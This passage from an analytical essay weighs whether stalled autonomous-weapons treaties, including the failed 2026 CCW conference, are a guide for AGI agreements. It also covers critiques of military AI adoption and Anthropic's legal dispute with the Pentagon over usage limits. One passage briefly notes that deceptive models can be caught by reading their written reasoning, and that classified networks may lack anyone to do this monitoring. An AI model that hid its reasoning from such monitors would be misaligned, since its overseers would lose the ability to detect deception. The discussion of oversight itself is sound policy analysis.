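Bogosian suggested looking at the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines. He regarded a mine as technically an autonomous weapon, because it goes off without anyone deciding that it should. He asked whether the treaty had taught anyone much that would help with AGI, and answered "Maybe". Aguirre thought the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was a better comparison. He believed it had made the world more stable and had also benefited the biotechnology industry, which escaped a reputation for making horrifying weapons.

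The landmine treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention differ most in who joined. Smaller and middle-sized states and campaigners led the landmine treaty and negotiated it outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia, as Bogosian's view of arms control would predict. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but they already had nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones, and the convention has no inspection system. The Soviet Union later ran a large secret biological weapons programme.

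If the aim is to set a precedent for AGI, Aguirre picked the right model. Only a few countries are close to building AGI, so an agreement that left them out would be almost worthless, however many others signed. A lack of inspections would be a worse flaw in an AGI agreement than it was in 1972, because a state that cheated might gain a decisive advantage. A treaty like Ottawa could still protect many people from autonomous weapons, but it would show only that states with little to lose can agree among themselves.

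### The November 2026 conference

The precedent argument also applies if a treaty fails. Governments that would learn to cooperate on AI from a successful treaty may instead learn from a failed one that a few states can block a popular agreement with little consequence. The CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, was the clearest test so far.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. More than 100 states wanted new law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). But the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

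Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Russia kept out observers, including the European Union, and that the other delegates carried on informally to get around its veto. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

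*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that advocates for such rules. Earlier in the week, a clear majority of states had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. During Friday night, these states gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the draft contained neither. Russia's head of delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

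The parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and left open whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view the outcome positively or negatively. Tegmark complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". In a statement that Løvold quotes, he blamed the consensus principle for "an empty agreement".

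Nakamitsu has a point, because the talks could have ended with nothing. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of binding rules had softened their positions for fear of that. But the result is strong evidence against Aguirre's second premise. After more than a decade of discussion, countries had not even agreed to start negotiating on the subject he had called the easiest win for military powers.

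### Three readings of the failure

The most pessimistic interpretation of states' failure to limit autonomous weapons is that agreements on AGI will be even harder to reach. If governments won't limit cheap drones, they seem unlikely to limit a technology that could bring them far more power. Aguirre may also have been right that autonomous weapons were the easier problem.

A milder version is that governments should agree on AGI early, before their armies depend on it. Bogosian had predicted that agreement on autonomous weapons would become harder as the weapons became more useful. By 2026 drones were central to the war in Ukraine, and the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command only a month before the conference. But timing can't be the whole explanation. Aguirre noted in 2020 that the United States was already arguing against a treaty, even though its own policy largely disallowed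 fully autonomous lethal weapons.

Tegmark and Løvold blame the consensus rule, and Løvold wants states to pursue binding rules elsewhere. The consensus rule explains the weak wording well, since more than 100 of the 128 parties wanted something stronger. In a forum that votes, such as the UN General Assembly, those states could start negotiations without Russia's permission. But the consensus rule doesn't explain why Russia, the United States and several American allies resisted binding rules, and a different voting procedure would not change their minds. The likely result is a treaty with a membership like the Ottawa Treaty's. Anna Hehir of FLI warned on NPR that individuals and criminal groups will be able to buy or build the weapons. The treaty could still help with that danger, because a hundred governments could restrict sales, but it would be a weak precedent for AGI.

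Efforts to regulate autonomous weapons may be a poor guide to regulating AGI. States want drones that obey them, but an AGI that nobody could control would endanger even the state that built it, so governments that believed in the danger would have a selfish reason to agree on limits. The United States and Britain both resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva, yet both have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, where a machine's mistake could destroy them too. Limits on AGI might also be easier to verify, because training the most capable AI takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide, whereas almost anyone can put together an armed drone. But governments may not believe in the danger, and would then want AGI much more than any drone.

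All three readings predict what happened at the November conference, but a vote in another forum would help show which is right. If Britain, Japan or South Korea then joined a treaty, or the United States changed its practice without joining, the consensus rule was probably a large part of the problem. If every government that resisted in Geneva stayed out, the rule mattered much less than the disagreement behind it.

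The other two readings can only be told apart with evidence from talks about AGI. If the United States and China reached a verified agreement on AGI while the weapons talks remained stuck, that would show that the weapons were a poor proxy. If AGI talks failed because the same governments refused binding limits for the same reasons, the gloomy reading would look right. Aguirre's third premise would be supported only if AGI negotiators reused definitions, inspection methods or working relationships from the weapons talks.

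## Whether talk of extinction diverts attention from military AI in use

Some AI ethics scholars think the existential-risk camp hurts the campaign against autonomous weapons more than it helps. Their mildest complaint is that talk of extinction draws concern away from the harm AI already does to people. A more serious one is that it speeds up military adoption of AI. Fairly good evidence suggests that talk of extinction does not reduce concern about present harms, but almost none of that evidence is about military AI.

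### Crowding out present harms

The charge that talk of extinction diverts attention from military AI already in use became common in 2023, when hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That June, the journal Nature published an editorial against "doomsday talk". Its editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. They also complained that executives and technologists dominated the debate. They said a real race to build military AI was raising the risk of catastrophic conflict, which they called "doomsday, perhaps, but not of the sort much discussed".

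That was a fair description of the headlines, but FLI had been warning about the same military race since 2015.

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, argued in MIT Technology Review in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing harms diverts money and lawmakers' attention from those harms. She applied this argument to weapons, saying that governments worried about lethal AI could adopt the protections that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had long sought, without believing that AI will destroy humanity. She is right that the case for a ban doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, since the 2015 letter never mentioned it. But that doesn't mean a government that fears extinction is less likely to support a ban.

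Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the charge as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it does these things, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

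They find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if talk of extinction diverted attention from present harms. Attention to one danger can also draw attention to others. They concede some trade-offs, because work such as removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

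Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer, though anyone can check the examples. A bigger limitation is that none of the effects in the first premise concerns armies. The reconstruction of the argument mostly omits Nature's point about military competition.

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on Erich Grunewald's 2023 check of whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other AI harms. Grunewald, who works on AI governance and places himself closer to the existential-risk camp, looked at new policies, internet searches, social media followings and grants. President Biden's executive order on AI that autumn covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as larger dangers. The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation $1.33 million in August 2023, more than in any earlier year he listed. But in Britain, three of the four discussions of risk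 at the government's AI Safety Summit were about existential risk. Grunewald counted this as weak evidence of crowding out.

He also estimated how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 other topics. The effect on searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" was indistinguishable from zero. Those searches fell by half a standard deviation after the extinction debate took off, the largest fall of the 14, but he found no sign in his model that the debate had caused it. He acknowledged that the model left out other possible causes and was weak evidence.

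*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this more directly. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them much more. Because the researchers chose who read what, they could rule out many of the alternative explanations that Grunewald's search data leave open. But reading a few headlines is very different from spending a year in a legislature where one subject dominates the agenda.

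All this evidence is about public attention and civilian policy. Armies decide what to buy, and how carefully to test it, largely out of public view. They could lower their standards even if public concern about present harms stayed the same.

### Speeding up military adoption

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have helped to lower those standards. Both researchers work at the AI Now Institute. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

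1. Safety engineers need a risk threshold, a level of risk above which somebody must act. They then need evidence that a system stays below it in a particular use.
2. In a democracy, elected representatives and regulators set the threshold, with engineers supplying the numbers. Nobody has set one for AI.
3. AI companies and safety groups have filled the gap with looser ideas of safety, which concern a model's hypothetical abilities and intentions.
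4. They use a supposed arms race with China, along with speculative existential risks, to justify adopting AI quickly.
5. Armies therefore accept systems that appear safe but would fail established military tests. Such systems may hit the wrong targets or be easy for an enemy to sabotage.

Khlaaf and West take their model from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people. He did this work during the arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and West don't think a race with China excuses skipping such work. Engineers now often express thresholds as safety integrity levels. The strictest level allows a safety system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and the loosest allows at most one failure in ten.

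According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies' safety frameworks do not set definite standards. A company may promise to show that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or saying what probability would be acceptable. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, but AI companies test models on general tasks, and a high score on puzzles is little evidence that a model can tell a tank from a bus.

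This part of the argument is convincing because a targeting system that doesn't tend to deceive anyone can still mistake an ambulance for an army truck, and research on loss of control won't necessarily reveal the mistake. Khlaaf and West also point to the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which studied models like those behind chatbots. It evaluated their general capabilities instead of using traditional military safety methods, and ended with a new unit for "rapid" experimentation. The US Navy's chief information officer, by contrast, did not recommend commercial models for operational use.

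The claim that existential-risk talk causes the hurry is weaker, because it combines the fear of losing control of AI, which is a reason to slow down, with the fear that China will get ahead, which is a reason to speed up. Khlaaf and West quote Vice President JD Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety" as a sign that AI safety researchers have taken away the word's engineering meaning. It could just as easily be a sign that the politicians in a hurry don't share the existential-risk camp's worries.

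Some people have both fears, however. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned for years about catastrophic risks from AI. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) also wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. He gave this as the reason Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. "Existential" here refers to the survival of democracies rather than of humanity, but the reasoning is very close to what Khlaaf and West describe.

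### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Amodei's statement was also a refusal. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026, the company's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

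In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he would perhaps compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

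Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for the company on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for public criticism. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain risk designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

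Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Its supporters included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

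The dispute counts against the idea that fear of extinction drives military adoption, because the officials who wanted the limits removed had little patience with such fears. Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts appeared under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism". When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned of human extinction, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, responded that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Michael added that the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

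But Anthropic had helped to bring general-purpose models into classified work, and critics objected to such work before the dispute began. The host of an interview with Heidy Khlaaf, which the AI Now Institute reproduces, says in her introduction that she finds some leading AI companies "far too cavalier" about using AI in high-risk situations, and mentions Anthropic's partnership with the defence contractor Palantir. The Pentagon did vet Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and it approved Claude under strict rules for cloud security, but such checks are meant to protect information and don't establish how often a model misreads a satellite image.

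Anthropic argued against autonomous warfare partly on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it. Khlaaf and West would presumably welcome a judgment about a specific use, but their standard also requires a maximum error rate that Claude must meet before anyone connects it to a weapon. They would ask for the same figure for the intelligence analysis that Anthropic allowed, since an error there can also lead to a strike on the wrong building.

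At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI helped to justify treating Anthropic as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. One called the model "a fundamental black box". Yet the government had conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other model of that kind, so if unpredictability were enough to exclude Anthropic, it would also exclude the companies that replaced it.

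### A lasting alliance or agreement on one limit

In 2023 Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch was among those urging people to concentrate on known problems with AI instead of speculative ones, as Swoboda and colleagues note. In 2026 her organisation and the Future of Life Institute took the same side. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) criticised the Pentagon for rejecting Anthropic's limits, and the institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026) commended the company for defending them. Their agreement on weapons predated this dispute, since Human Rights Watch had drawn Russell into the subject in 2013, but it was new for a leading AI company to risk a large part of its business for the same limit.

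Anthropic's reasons differed from Tegmark's, though. The company might drop its objection to autonomous warfare once Claude became reliable enough. Tegmark would still object, because he thinks even reliable autonomous weapons would threaten human dignity and spread to terrorists and hostile states. He also wanted the limits written into law, so that people's rights would not depend on a company's internal policy. Many of Anthropic's supporters in court, including free-speech groups, retired military officers and 149 former judges, may have cared less about weapons than about the government punishing a supplier for saying no.

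Tegmark's worry about relying on companies soon proved justified. His statement also praised OpenAI, which announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. OpenAI said the agreement protected the same limits, but Alex Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that some analysts found large loopholes. Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to keep Google from accepting "all lawful use", but in April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract included wording that the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner points out that this wording was not binding.

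Turner also criticises Russell. On 25 February, two days before Anthropic's deadline, both were in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), whose steering committee Russell chairs. By Turner's account, Russell agreed to push for a public statement supporting Anthropic. At the closing session he told the audience that the association would probably poll its members, and he called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket". But when Turner asked what Google and OpenAI should do, Russell said that taking the same stand seemed to be "up to them". Turner says the association's interim director had texted him before the session that Russell would sign a statement, either for the association if two thirds of its members agreed or in his own name if they didn't. No poll or statement followed. Turner writes that the director's explanations kept changing,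 and included the claim that Anthropic had already made its position clear.

Turner's account is one-sided. He acknowledges that readers can't check how he describes private conversations, and he gives the association's reasons only in his own words. If he is right, Russell missed an unusually good chance to influence how a real army uses AI, but that would not show that concern about extinction diverted his attention. Nothing in the account suggests that Russell stayed silent because he thought extinction more urgent, and Turner attributes the inaction of senior AI figures partly to fear of the Trump administration.

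Turner opposed the Google deal for reasons that come from both camps. He objected to machines killing people and to AI drawing up profiles of government critics. He also feared loss of control, because one of the best ways to catch a deceptive model is to read its written reasoning, and there may be nobody on a closed military network trained to do that. Independent testing and monitoring of military AI would therefore help both camps. Khlaaf and West could get error rates for particular uses, and safety researchers could look for signs of deception.

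The limits Anthropic defended left out most military AI. Amodei stressed that the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and its surveillance limit protected only Americans. The ban on autonomous warfare did not cover software such as Maven, which recommends targets for a person to approve. AI ethics scholars could fairly accuse the campaign against killer robots of diversion too, if it drew attention to weapons that choose their own targets and away from officers who approve a computer's suggestions too fast to check them. FLI and Anthropic could answer by supporting binding tests for targeting software that leaves approval to a person, though Anthropic would then lose some of the military work it was willing to do.
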